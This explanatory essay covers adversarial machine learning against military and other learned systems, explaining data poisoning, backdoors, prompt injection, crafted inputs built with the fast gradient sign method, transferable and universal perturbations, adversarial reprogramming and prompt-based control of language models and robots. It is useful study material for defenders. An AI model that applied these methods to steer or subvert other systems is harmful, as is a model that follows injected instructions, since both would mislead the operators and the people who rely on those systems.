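# How adversaries can turn machine-learning systems against their owners, in war and elsewhere

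## How learned systems take in data, and where an attacker can reach them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns its behaviour from data, and of defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the attacks as ones that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems". It dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. It also counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

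Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but for a learned system they write a procedure that fits a model to examples. The fitting produces the rules as a long list of numbers that few people can interpret. Anyone who can shape the examples, or the inputs the system receives later, can therefore influence what it does without touching its code. Armed forces now use learned systems to pick out targets, steer drones and draw up strike options, and in a war the enemy supplies much of what those systems take in. It is much less clear how much control this gives an attacker, since someone who can make a system fail more often may not be able to make it do a particular thing.

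### A vehicle detector, from first photograph to field use

Suppose an army wants a small drone that can find military vehicles from the air. (The army is made up, but the steps are the usual ones.)

Engineers start by gathering tens of thousands of aerial images, some from the army's own flights, some from a contractor and some from public collections on the internet. People then draw a box around each vehicle in the images and label it, for example as a tank, truck or bus. The training procedure treats each label as the correct answer, even if it is wrong.

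Engineers usually download a model that another organisation has trained on a very large set of general photographs, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own labelled images. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch because the downloaded model already responds to edges, textures and shapes.

The model itself is a formula, f, with millions of adjustable numbers in it. These are its weights, w for short. Given an image x, it returns an answer f_w(x), which here means a set of boxes, with a vehicle type and a confidence score for each. Training is a search for the weights that bring the answers as close as possible to the labels across all n training images:

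```
training:  choose w to minimise  (1/n) × Σ loss( f_w(x_i), y_i )
use:       answer = f_w(x)
```

Here y_i is the label of image x_i, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The computer runs a batch of images through the model, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then test the model on images they kept out of training, freeze the weights and deploy the model by loading them onto the drone. After deployment, only the bottom line runs. The model takes in camera frames and outputs boxes, and an operator or an autopilot acts on them.

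Nothing in the training line refers to tanks. Any pattern that correlates with the label will lower the loss, so if most of the tank photographs happen to show summer fields, green ground may come to count as evidence for a tank. A frame from January is then out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the model's answers become unreliable. Something like this may explain a figure in the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). In 2024, the algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI platform, reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow. Snow was enough to halve the accuracy without an adversary, though the figure is two years old and newer models may well do better.

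After the flight, contractors label the new footage, engineers fine-tune the model on it, and an update goes out to the fleet. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, includes this loop in its general model of an AI system, which has a training side, an operation side, and continuous or periodic fine-tuning on data from operations. The loop keeps the detector current, but it also means that anything the enemy puts in front of the camera may later be used to train the model.

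A system can also look things up during operation, which is called retrieval. A detector alone doesn't need to do this. But if the army passes the detector's reports to a language model that writes the daily intelligence summary, that model will probably fetch earlier reports, maps and web pages and work from them.

### Where an outsider can reach in

An outsider might be able to reach almost everything represented by the symbols in those two lines: the training images, the labels, the weights, and the image that arrives in use. An outsider might also reach the code that does the minimising. The table below gives a rough list of the points of access for the detector and the summary-writer behind it. The last column uses Vassilev and colleagues' names for what the attacker controls.

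| Point of access | How an outsider might reach it | NIST's name |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Paint, cover, move or imitate the vehicles that the camera films | Testing data control |
| The sensor | Send false light or radio signals into it | Testing data control |
| Public training data | Post images online, or buy a web domain that a dataset still points to | Training data control |
| Contracted data and labels | Infiltrate, bribe or break into the firm that supplies them | Training data control |
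| The downloaded model | Publish a tampered model and wait for someone to build on it | Model control |
| Training code and updates | Tamper with a software library or with the update on its way to the drone | Source code control, model control |
| Documents looked up in use | Plant text in a page or file that the system will fetch | Resource control |
| The model's answers | Submit inputs and record what comes back | Query access |

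These points of access differ greatly in difficulty. The enemy is already in the scene and can change it without breaking in. The army's own training pipeline is harder to get into, and part of it is classified. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department wants its own data centres because it can't train a model on a classified data set with computing power from commercial ones.

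Secure computing protects only one part of the pipeline. It does nothing about malicious behaviour in a model that engineers downloaded before the classified work began, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behaviour survived the next user's fine-tuning. It also helps little with footage of the enemy's vehicles, because the enemy chose what to do in view of the camera, however secret the army keeps the footage afterwards.

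### Goal, knowledge and access

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The table covers the last of these.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals using categories from ordinary computer security. An availability breakdown keeps users from getting timely and reliable answers, as when the detector draws so many false boxes that the operator switches it off. An integrity violation makes the system produce answers that serve the attacker, as when the detector labels tanks as buses. A privacy compromise reveals information to the attacker, such as which places appeared in the training images. For generative systems, which produce text or images, there is also misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the system's outputs.

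The question of control is mostly about integrity, which covers a wide range of failures, from a single tank slipping past a detector once to an enemy being able to blind the detector whenever it likes.

Researchers usually classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and at most can send the model inputs and see its answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that any user has.

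That reasoning fits a commercial web service better than a weapon. An enemy can't normally send the army's detector ten thousand test images and read off the confidence scores. It can watch where the drones go, but that gives it much less information. But drones crash, and an enemy who recovers one with readable weights in its memory has most of what a white-box attack requires. Without the weights, an attacker can build a stand-in model, work out an attack on it and hope for transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another.

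A complete threat model for the detector might then describe an attacker who wants the drone to miss one column of tanks on one road, knows the make of the drone but not the detector's weights, and has paint and netting but no access to the training data. An experiment in which researchers know every weight and adjust individual pixels can be sound and still not show whether this attacker would succeed.

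### The main attacks and their names

Four kinds of attack matter most for control:

- A crafted input is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. NIST's term is adversarial example, and the attack is evasion.
- Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker who plants one through the data needs access twice, once to the training set and once to the input in use, where the trigger has to turn up again.
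- Prompt injection puts instructions into material that a language model reads, and the model then follows them. It is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

These terms come from NIST's 2025 edition. Its successor, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a draft released on November 9, 2026 and open for comment until December 18. It builds on the earlier editions and also sorts attacks by stage of the life cycle, then by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and the draft has a new index for these. The draft also uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems", but only the wording has changed. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial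 intelligence (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize NIST's scheme for listing the same technique in several places. Model poisoning, for example, has three separate identification numbers, because NIST sorts attacks by kind of system and by goal before it sorts them by method. Their own scheme sorts by method alone and has eleven types, which is probably easier for a practitioner with a checklist. But the goal still matters for the question of control, since an attacker can use the same method either to wreck the detector or to steer it.

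### Which military systems are learned

Many real systems resemble the made-up detector. According to the Brennan Center, the American arms company Anduril sells drones whose software lets them navigate hostile surroundings, communicate with one another and potentially strike with little or no human involvement. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons of this general kind for 2026.

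Decision-support systems, which sift data and recommend targets, plans or assessments to commanders, are further from the weapon and take in far more data. The data-analytics company Palantir builds the best-known one, the Maven Smart System, which belongs to the Pentagon's central AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent describes it as the department's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and merging intelligence. Maven uses image recognition and draws on satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors. According to the Brennan Center, as of March 2026 it also incorporated Claude, a general-purpose language model from the company Anthropic.

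Mazol put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't distinguish targets the software proposed from those it only displayed.

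Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, illustrate how such a system might work. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual movements. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead.

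Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that although a human formally authorises the strike, the software has already framed the decision. One can also infer from their example that an opponent who suspected such a system was in use could stage the conversations, park the vehicles and write the posts.

### What falls outside

An intruder who steals a password and deletes the target list attacks a learned system without exploiting how it learns. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, but the two kinds of attack can overlap in practice. If an intruder hacks into a contractor's server and changes the training labels, the next training run will produce a poisoned detector. Kiribuchi and colleagues even include Rowhammer, which exploits electrical disturbances between neighbouring memory cells, on their list of attacks on AI.

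Jamming drowns a radio link or a satellite-navigation signal in noise. It works just as well against a drone that runs on hand-written rules, because it blocks the input rather than causing a model to misinterpret it. Spoofing, which replaces the true signal with a false one, is closer to an attack on the model itself, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways count spoofed sensor data among the ways to mislead a decision-support system.

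Machine-learning systems can also cause harm without an attacker. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish adversarial compromise from misalignment, where a system pursues something its operators didn't intend even though nobody tampered with it, and from automation bias, where operators trust its output too much. Owners can also use a working system in harmful ways. The Brennan Center worries about mass surveillance of Americans, and it cites media investigations which found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. These problems affect how much an attacker would gain, since analysts who have no time to check recommendations would have no time to check for manipulation.

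## What it means to control a learned system

According to a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article on data poisoning, a machine trained on poisoned data "could be controlled by the enemy" when it encounters the right pattern in the field, and so could every other machine trained on the same data. In *AI Hacking*, an article for a US defence information centre, Kurtz (2025) also warns of systems "turned against their creators" but gives no measurements.

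The Naval Institute article illustrates the danger with a scenario that students at Texas A&M investigated. An attacker adds a faint pixel pattern to some of the stop-sign images used to train a self-driving car. Later the attacker puts the same pattern on a real speed-limit sign, and the car misclassifies it as a stop sign and brakes on the highway. That could kill someone, but the attacker can only use the pattern to make the car brake, not to drive it to a chosen address. People call both abilities "control", and an army deciding what to connect to a learned system needs to know which one an enemy could get.

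### Five degrees of control

The table sets out a rough ladder, with the vehicle detector from the previous section as the example.

| What the attacker can do | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Degrade performance | The detector makes more mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which |
| Cause some error | The detector gets one particular tank wrong, in whatever way |
| Cause a chosen error | The detector labels that tank as a bus |
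| Cause a chosen error on cue | The detector labels any tank as a bus when the tank carries a certain mark, and otherwise works normally |
| Steer the system through open-ended tasks | The attacker sets a goal and the system works out the steps (a detector can't do this, but software that plans the drone's flights might) |

Finer control over a model is generally harder to achieve. If y is the correct label of an image x, an attacker who wants any error needs only f_w(x) ≠ y, while one who wants a particular wrong label t needs f_w(x) = t. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 satisfy the first condition and one satisfies the second. *Once a MAN* (2019), a paper on attacks with many possible targets, accordingly treats the first kind of attack as much easier. Harder attacks aren't always more valuable, though. An enemy might well prefer making every detector on the front unreliable for an hour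 to having one tank classified as a bus.

Two experiments from 2026 show the gap between the bottom and the top of the ladder. Both concern vision-language-action models, which turn a written instruction and camera images into a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed an adversarial patch from the first moments of a robot's run and kept it in view for the rest of the run. The robots completed far fewer tasks, in simulation and in the real world. The attack was designed to disrupt the robots, so the attacker didn't choose what they did instead.

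Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to make robots produce an outcome chosen by the attacker. In their main example, a small change to the text of an instruction makes the robot put a bowl on a plate, though the instruction still reads as an order to put it on the stove. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot achieved the attacker's result and failed at the ordered task, and the instruction never mentioned the attacker's goal. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on seven of the nine models they tested. One wrong movement would not have been enough, because each movement changes the next camera image and the robot still has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release in the right order.

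This is probably as close to the top of the ladder as a tabletop task allows. But the attacker had a good deal of help. Under the threat model, the attacker can write the robot's instruction and test candidates on the same model in the same setting. The researchers also checked beforehand that the robot could do the attacker's task when asked plainly, so the attack selected from things the robot could already do.

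### The reachable set

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines such as aircraft and chemical plants, offers a more exact definition. Let s be the situation, meaning everything the attacker can't change, and let A be the set of alterations the attacker can make. The reachable set is then

```
R(s, A) = { y : some alteration in A makes the system output y in situation s }
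```

An attacker who can alter only the input changes x in the formula f_w(x), while one who can alter the training data changes the weights w. In both cases, the threat model determines A, and the system's reachable set is undefined until someone specifies a threat model.

An output is either in the set or not, which is too crude a distinction for most real systems. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit published by Apple, therefore adds an error margin, a minimum probability below which an output counts as unreached, and a share of starting situations from which an output must be reachable. In its example, a conversation can open in four ways, and the user then asks for a sentence of between one and ten words. If the model can produce each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 words from three of the four openings, those lengths are controllable from 75 percent of starting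 situations.

An attacker's control consists of the reachable set and four other quantities. Precision is how close the output comes to what the attacker wanted. Reliability is the attack success rate. Persistence is how long the attack keeps working as the situation changes or the owner updates the model. Stealth is how little the owner notices, and high clean accuracy improves it. An attacker who can get any label, but only one time in fifty, has a wider reachable set but lower reliability than one who can get a single wrong label every time for a year.

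Under the definition, the attacker can also see the situation before choosing the alteration. An enemy painting a tank can't, since the same paint has to work at noon and at dusk, and from every angle the drone might take. Finding one alteration that works in many situations is harder than finding a separate one for each.

### Counting control in bits

Picking one of N possible outputs takes log₂ N bits, so the number of outputs limits how much an attacker can dictate with each input:

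| System | Possible outputs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no detector | 2 | 1 bit per input |
| Ten-class recogniser | 10 | about 3.3 bits per input |
| Thousand-class recogniser | 1,000 | about 10 bits per input |
| Language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens | 50,000 for each token | about 15.6 bits per token |
| Agent that runs commands | Commands of any length, one after another | No fixed ceiling |

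(Tokens are the words and word-pieces in which language models read and write.)

An agent differs from the other systems because its outputs affect its later inputs. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a deployed model as part of a loop in which the model acts, the environment responds, and the response becomes part of the next input. An attacker who dictates one command, such as opening a certain file, may therefore also dictate what the model reads next.

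These figures are upper limits, and unreliable control provides fewer bits. Suppose an attacker can make a yes/no detector give the intended answer, whether yes or no, three times out of four. By the usual formula for a noisy channel, that provides about 0.19 bits of control rather than one. But a single alteration can provide many bits if it works on many inputs. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, computed one pattern of pixel changes that, when added to 160 different images, made a recogniser assign each image its own randomly chosen label out of 1,000. That amounts to about 1,600 bits. This was a white-box attack in which Fort could set every pixel, so paint on a real object would achieve far less.

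The number of bits an attacker controls measures how many outputs they can choose between, not how much harm they can do. A yes/no detector gives an attacker one bit, whether its output lights a lamp on a console or fires a gun. Small outputs can also add up over many frames. The drone's detector returns boxes, and in a frame of 640 by 480 pixels the centre of a box can be in 307,200 places, which is about 18 bits. If an autopilot flies towards the box, an attacker who can move the box from frame to frame can steer the drone, but if the software only counts boxes for a daily report, the attacker can only falsify the count. The system's possible outputs, and what its owner has connected them to, therefore limit the damage from any attack on the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

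### Making a network do another job

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) was an early study of how far an attacker can get through the input alone. It distinguished attacks that cause any error or a specific error from attacks that make a network perform a task of the attacker's choosing, without the attacker having to work out the answers.

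"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes experiments on six networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. To make a network do a new task, such as counting the squares in a small picture, the researchers placed the picture in the middle of a large image and filled the border with a computed pattern. They assigned the first ten categories to the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares. They then adjusted the border, without changing the network's weights, until the network's answers matched the right counts. They used the same border for every picture.

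The networks counted squares correctly 98 to almost 100 percent of the time. They classified handwritten digits with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten classes with 59 to 69 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made hardly any difference, so the networks weren't simply relying on a likeness between digits and photographs. With random weights instead of trained ones, five of the six networks scored only 10 to 45 percent on the digits.

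A simple linear model can't be repurposed like this. If x is the picture and p the border, its output is

```
output = v_x · x + v_p · p
```

where v_x and v_p are fixed weights. The border adds the same amount whatever the picture shows, so it can push the model towards one answer but can't change how the model treats the picture. Reprogramming requires a network in which the border and the picture interact.

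Reprogramming a network doesn't enlarge the set of outputs an attacker can reach. The network still returns one of its 1,000 labels, and the attacker has to interpret "white shark" as "three", for example. Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about theft of computing power and uses a service's provider would forbid, which threaten a cloud company more than a gun crew. They also assumed the attacker knew the network's weights.

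Later work removed some of these restrictions. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to text, with and without knowledge of the model. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), it also works for attackers who can only submit queries, but it can fail, and it tends to succeed when inputs have many dimensions and small changes to them push the model in consistent directions. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still described the reasons it works as "largely a mystery". By then, engineers were starting to use the method as an ordinary tool. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a review, groups it with prompt tuning and prompting as ways to give an existing model a new job through its input. Asking a chatbot to translate a letter also assigns a job this way, but in plain words instead of the computed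 input used in the 2018 attack.

### Prompting as a control problem

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied the reachable set to language models. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, which the attacker could not change, and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the model output a chosen token next. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small by present standards.

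They could get the model to produce the token that really came next in the passage more than 97 percent of the time. This is their weakest evidence of control, since that token was often likely anyway. For the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the full range, from the most likely token to the least, the success rate fell to 46 percent on Falcon-7b. Some very unlikely tokens required adding four tokens or fewer to the prompt, and a token's likelihood was a poor predictor of how many it would require. Each success rate is a minimum, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. But each measures control over a single output token, and doesn't show that the same control extends to a paragraph or a plan.

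They also proved a limit for self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens influence one another. The layer's output is a sum of one part that comes mainly from the fixed text and another that comes mainly from the attacker's k tokens. Take the layer's output on the fixed text alone, and measure how far it points away from the output the attacker wants:

```
unreachable if   (off-target part of the fixed text's output)  >  k × γ
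```

Here γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the permitted size of the tokens' vectors. If the inequality holds at any position in the text, no choice of k tokens can cancel the off-target part. The right-hand side grows with k, so longer inputs leave fewer outputs out of reach, as *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes in its review of this work. An attacker who can plant a whole document is therefore less constrained than one who can plant only a phrase. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for control to be impossible, so control may still be impossible when the condition fails.

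In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that for almost all possible weights, a GPT-style transformer can produce any output given the right input. Safety training can't change this, because it only moves the model from one set of weights to another. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the input and study different parts of the network. Jiang and Haghtalab let the whole input vary freely, as vectors of real numbers, and consider the complete network. Bhargava and colleagues fix part of the input, limit the rest and study one layer. A general's main concern is whether the enemy can find a harmful input, and Jiang and Haghtalab stress that an input's existence doesn't mean an attacker could find it with a feasible amount of computation or information.

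The same mathematics applies to owners, who don't control their models especially well either. Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories of a given formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. None of the three became fully controllable within five turns without examples, but two did when given five examples. The best image generator they tested, when asked for between 0 and 20 objects, was typically off by about 3.5. These were ordinary requests rather than optimised attacks, so a determined attacker might reach more outputs. Within one family of language models, larger models were easier to control, which helps the owner only while the owner supplies the input.

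### The price of a bit

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much input an attacker has to control in order to fix a given amount of output. The attacker could change activations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it, and tried to make the model output an exact string of random tokens. The longest string the attacker could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled.

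In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available models, one token's activations fixed about 128 output tokens. Each token has 2,048 activations of 16 bits, and each output token carries about 15.6 bits, so

```
input bits per output bit  =  (2,048 × 16) / (128 × 15.6)  ≈  16
```

Attacks on the Pythia models required 15 to 25 bits, and the most required for any model was 49. Fort takes this as evidence that models are easy to attack when the attacker controls many more dimensions of input than of output. An image recogniser that takes in 150,528 numbers and returns one of 1,000 labels is an extreme case.

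Most attackers can't change a model's activations directly. Fort suggests that some could, where a system inserts images or retrieved documents into a language model in encoded form. When the attacker could only swap ordinary tokens, they had to swap about eight to control each output token of the smallest Pythia model. This attack needed a similar number of input bits per output bit as the attack on activations, but it was far weaker.

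Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later found a similar ratio of input bits to output bits in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, which studied compression rather than attacks. They adjusted a single input vector until a model reproduced a given text. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the vector held 32,768 bits and removed 2,100 to 2,300 bits of uncertainty about the text, or roughly one bit for every 15 bits of input. With an eight-billion-parameter model, one vector could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words, because the model could already guess much of the prose.

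Fort's figures are for forcing a model to produce text it has no tendency to produce. At the top of the ladder, an attacker who wants a plausible report or a working sequence of commands can leave most of the details to the model. Ten words of instruction may then yield pages of output, if the model follows them. The attacker has to specify less as the system becomes more capable.

### Hard cases

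If an enemy broadcasts false GPS signals to make a drone land in a field the enemy chose, that is control by the definition above. The degree of control is large because the reachable set includes much of the ground within the drone's range. But as with jamming, if the same signals would mislead a drone with hand-written rules just as well, the incident is evidence about satellite navigation, not machine learning.

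When fog happens to make a detector miss tanks, nobody is controlling the detector. An enemy that notices the weakness and moves only on foggy mornings gains some control, because it chooses conditions in which the detector is likely to make the error the enemy wants. If it makes its own smoke, it no longer has to wait for the weather. The three cases differ in how much the enemy can choose, but the images reaching the detector could be nearly identical in all of them, so footage of a failure can't establish by itself whether anyone was in control.

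Control is harder to judge when a user asks for something harmful. Say a soldier asks a planning assistant for a plan to shell a hospital, and gets one. If the force that owns the assistant permits such requests, the soldier hasn't taken control from anyone, and the force and the soldier are both to blame. If the force has forbidden them and the soldier found a wording that gets around the ban, the soldier is an attacker, and NIST calls this misuse enablement. The reachable set should therefore count only outputs that the owner didn't authorise that person to obtain, since otherwise every user of every working system would count as controlling it.

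Finally, a commander may ignore a correct warning. An attack on the model can't explain the resulting loss, but the enemy may have caused it by setting off false alarms with cheap decoys for a month, until the commander stopped listening. If "the system" means only the software, the enemy just degraded its performance, which is the lowest degree of control, but if it includes the people who act on the output, the enemy produced a chosen error at the moment it wanted one. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim about control has to specify which system it means.

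## Inputs crafted to make a model err

A change too small for people to see can make a model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image recogniser of the time, changed its answer.

### How small changes add up

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and outputs "tank" when the total is above zero and "bus" when it is below. An attacker lowers each input with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and raises each input with a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change takes 0.01 off the total, so all 1,000 together take off 10. A tank that scored 6 now scores −4, and the model classifies it as a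 bus.

Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. Adding or subtracting 0.01 at random typically shifts it by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out. A detector can therefore cope well with dust and camera grain but still fail on a crafted image that looks cleaner than a dusty or grainy one.

If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each input changes by only ε. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 inputs.

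Deep networks don't have one weight per input, but the attacker can get something similar from the loss. The attacker takes the calculation that training applies to the weights, applies it to the inputs instead, and moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

```
x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)
```

Here L is the loss for the correct label, ∇L is the list of its slopes (one per input), and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one pass through the network and back. That takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

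Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no ink and 1 is full ink. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A deeper network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers, so an owner couldn't catch the attack by looking for low-confidence answers. Even after the deeper network was trained on digits with random noise, its error rate on crafted ones stayed between 86 and 90 percent.

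The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a single step produced error rates of 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, whether ε was 2 or 32 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The larger ε probably added little because the slopes describe the loss only close to the original image. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the slopes after each one, and trim the result so that no input moves by more than ε.

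### Choosing the error, and reusing the pattern

The formula above pushes the model away from the right answer without choosing where it ends up. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker uses the loss for t and moves the other way:

```
x' = x − ε · sign(∇L_t)
```

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often one attack method succeeded against openly available models. In one set of tests, the method produced some wrong answer 64 percent of the time and the attacker's chosen answer 30 percent of the time. In another set, it produced the chosen answer 63 percent of the time, so the difficulty of the images can affect the success rate as much as the attacker's goal does.

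Both formulas produce an attack for a single image, which is little use against a drone whose camera delivers many new images a second. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that an attacker can instead compute one pattern in advance that misleads a network when added to most natural images. The pattern also tends to work on other networks.

An attacker gives up some control by using a universal pattern. *CD-UAP* (2020) points out that the early ones didn't let the attacker choose which classes of object they affected. This matters because an operator would soon notice a detector that misread everything, but might use one that failed only on tanks for weeks. *CD-UAP* therefore proposed patterns that affect only chosen classes. Fort's pattern for 160 images gave much finer control, but he computed it for images he already had.

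These attacks all edit the numbers in an image file. Physical patches on real vehicles are a harder problem.

### Attacking a model nobody has seen

Calculating ∇L requires the weights, so an enemy without them has to compute the crafted input on a stand-in model and rely on it transferring to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digits transferred, but fooled the target network less often. That network got 89.4 percent of digits wrong when they attacked it directly and 40.9 percent wrong when they computed the changes on a differently trained network.

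The choice of stand-in matters a lot. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes altered images that get shopping agents to ignore a price limit. Against GPT-4o, images computed on a single model worked 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on which stand-in was used. Images computed on both together worked 41 percent of the time, and adding more models raised this only to 45 percent. A change that misleads two models presumably relies on something they share, which the target is then more likely to share too.

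An attack is also more likely to work when the stand-in resembles the target. Models that take in pictures have an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers that the language part can process. In "Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish", the attack succeeded 82 percent of the time on a version of CLIP, a widely used public encoder, and 39 to 52 percent of the time on three others, though the paper describes these figures as rounded and preliminary. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that an attacker can work on the encoder alone and ignore the much larger language model behind it. An army that builds on a popular public encoder may therefore give the enemy a good stand-in, since the enemy can download the same encoder.

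But the attacker in these cases can't test the attack beforehand. A success rate of 45 percent is worrying for a company that receives a million images a day. It is much less attractive to a tank crew that has one road to cross and can't know whether its attempt will work.

### Why the weakness exists

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity makes networks vulnerable to these inputs. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and small changes then add up much as they do in the tank-and-bus example. The surprising success of a crude one-step attack supports this explanation, as does the same weakness in plain linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which can't account for the weakness in linear models.

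*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. If the linear account were right, an image and its altered version should fall in the same region. They fell in different ones, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account. That may be too strong, since the network could remain nearly linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if the slopes changed little at each one, but the results do contradict the simple version of the account.

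Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data instead. They call any number that one can calculate from an image a feature, f(x). With two classes and labels y of +1 and −1, they distinguish features like this (E is the average over the data, and δ is a change the attacker may make):

```
useful:   E[ y · f(x) ]  >  0
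robust:   E[ lowest value of  y · f(x + δ)  over all permitted δ ]  >  0
```

A tank's outline is useful for identifying it, and is also robust because faint changes to the pixels can't remove it. A faint texture might be just as useful for telling tanks from buses, but an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing. A model learns to use both in training because both lower the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such fragile features exist by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for all of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a new model on the result. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, the new model correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary, correctly labelled test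 photographs.

A stricter version of the experiment assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. Anything the model learned from the visible dogs would then lower its test score. It still scored 43.7 percent on a test where guessing would give 10 percent, and 64.4 percent on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The model could only have got this accuracy from the faint alterations, so they must contain patterns associated with real cats.

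The same account explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled set, and attacks transferred most often to the kinds that learned most from it.

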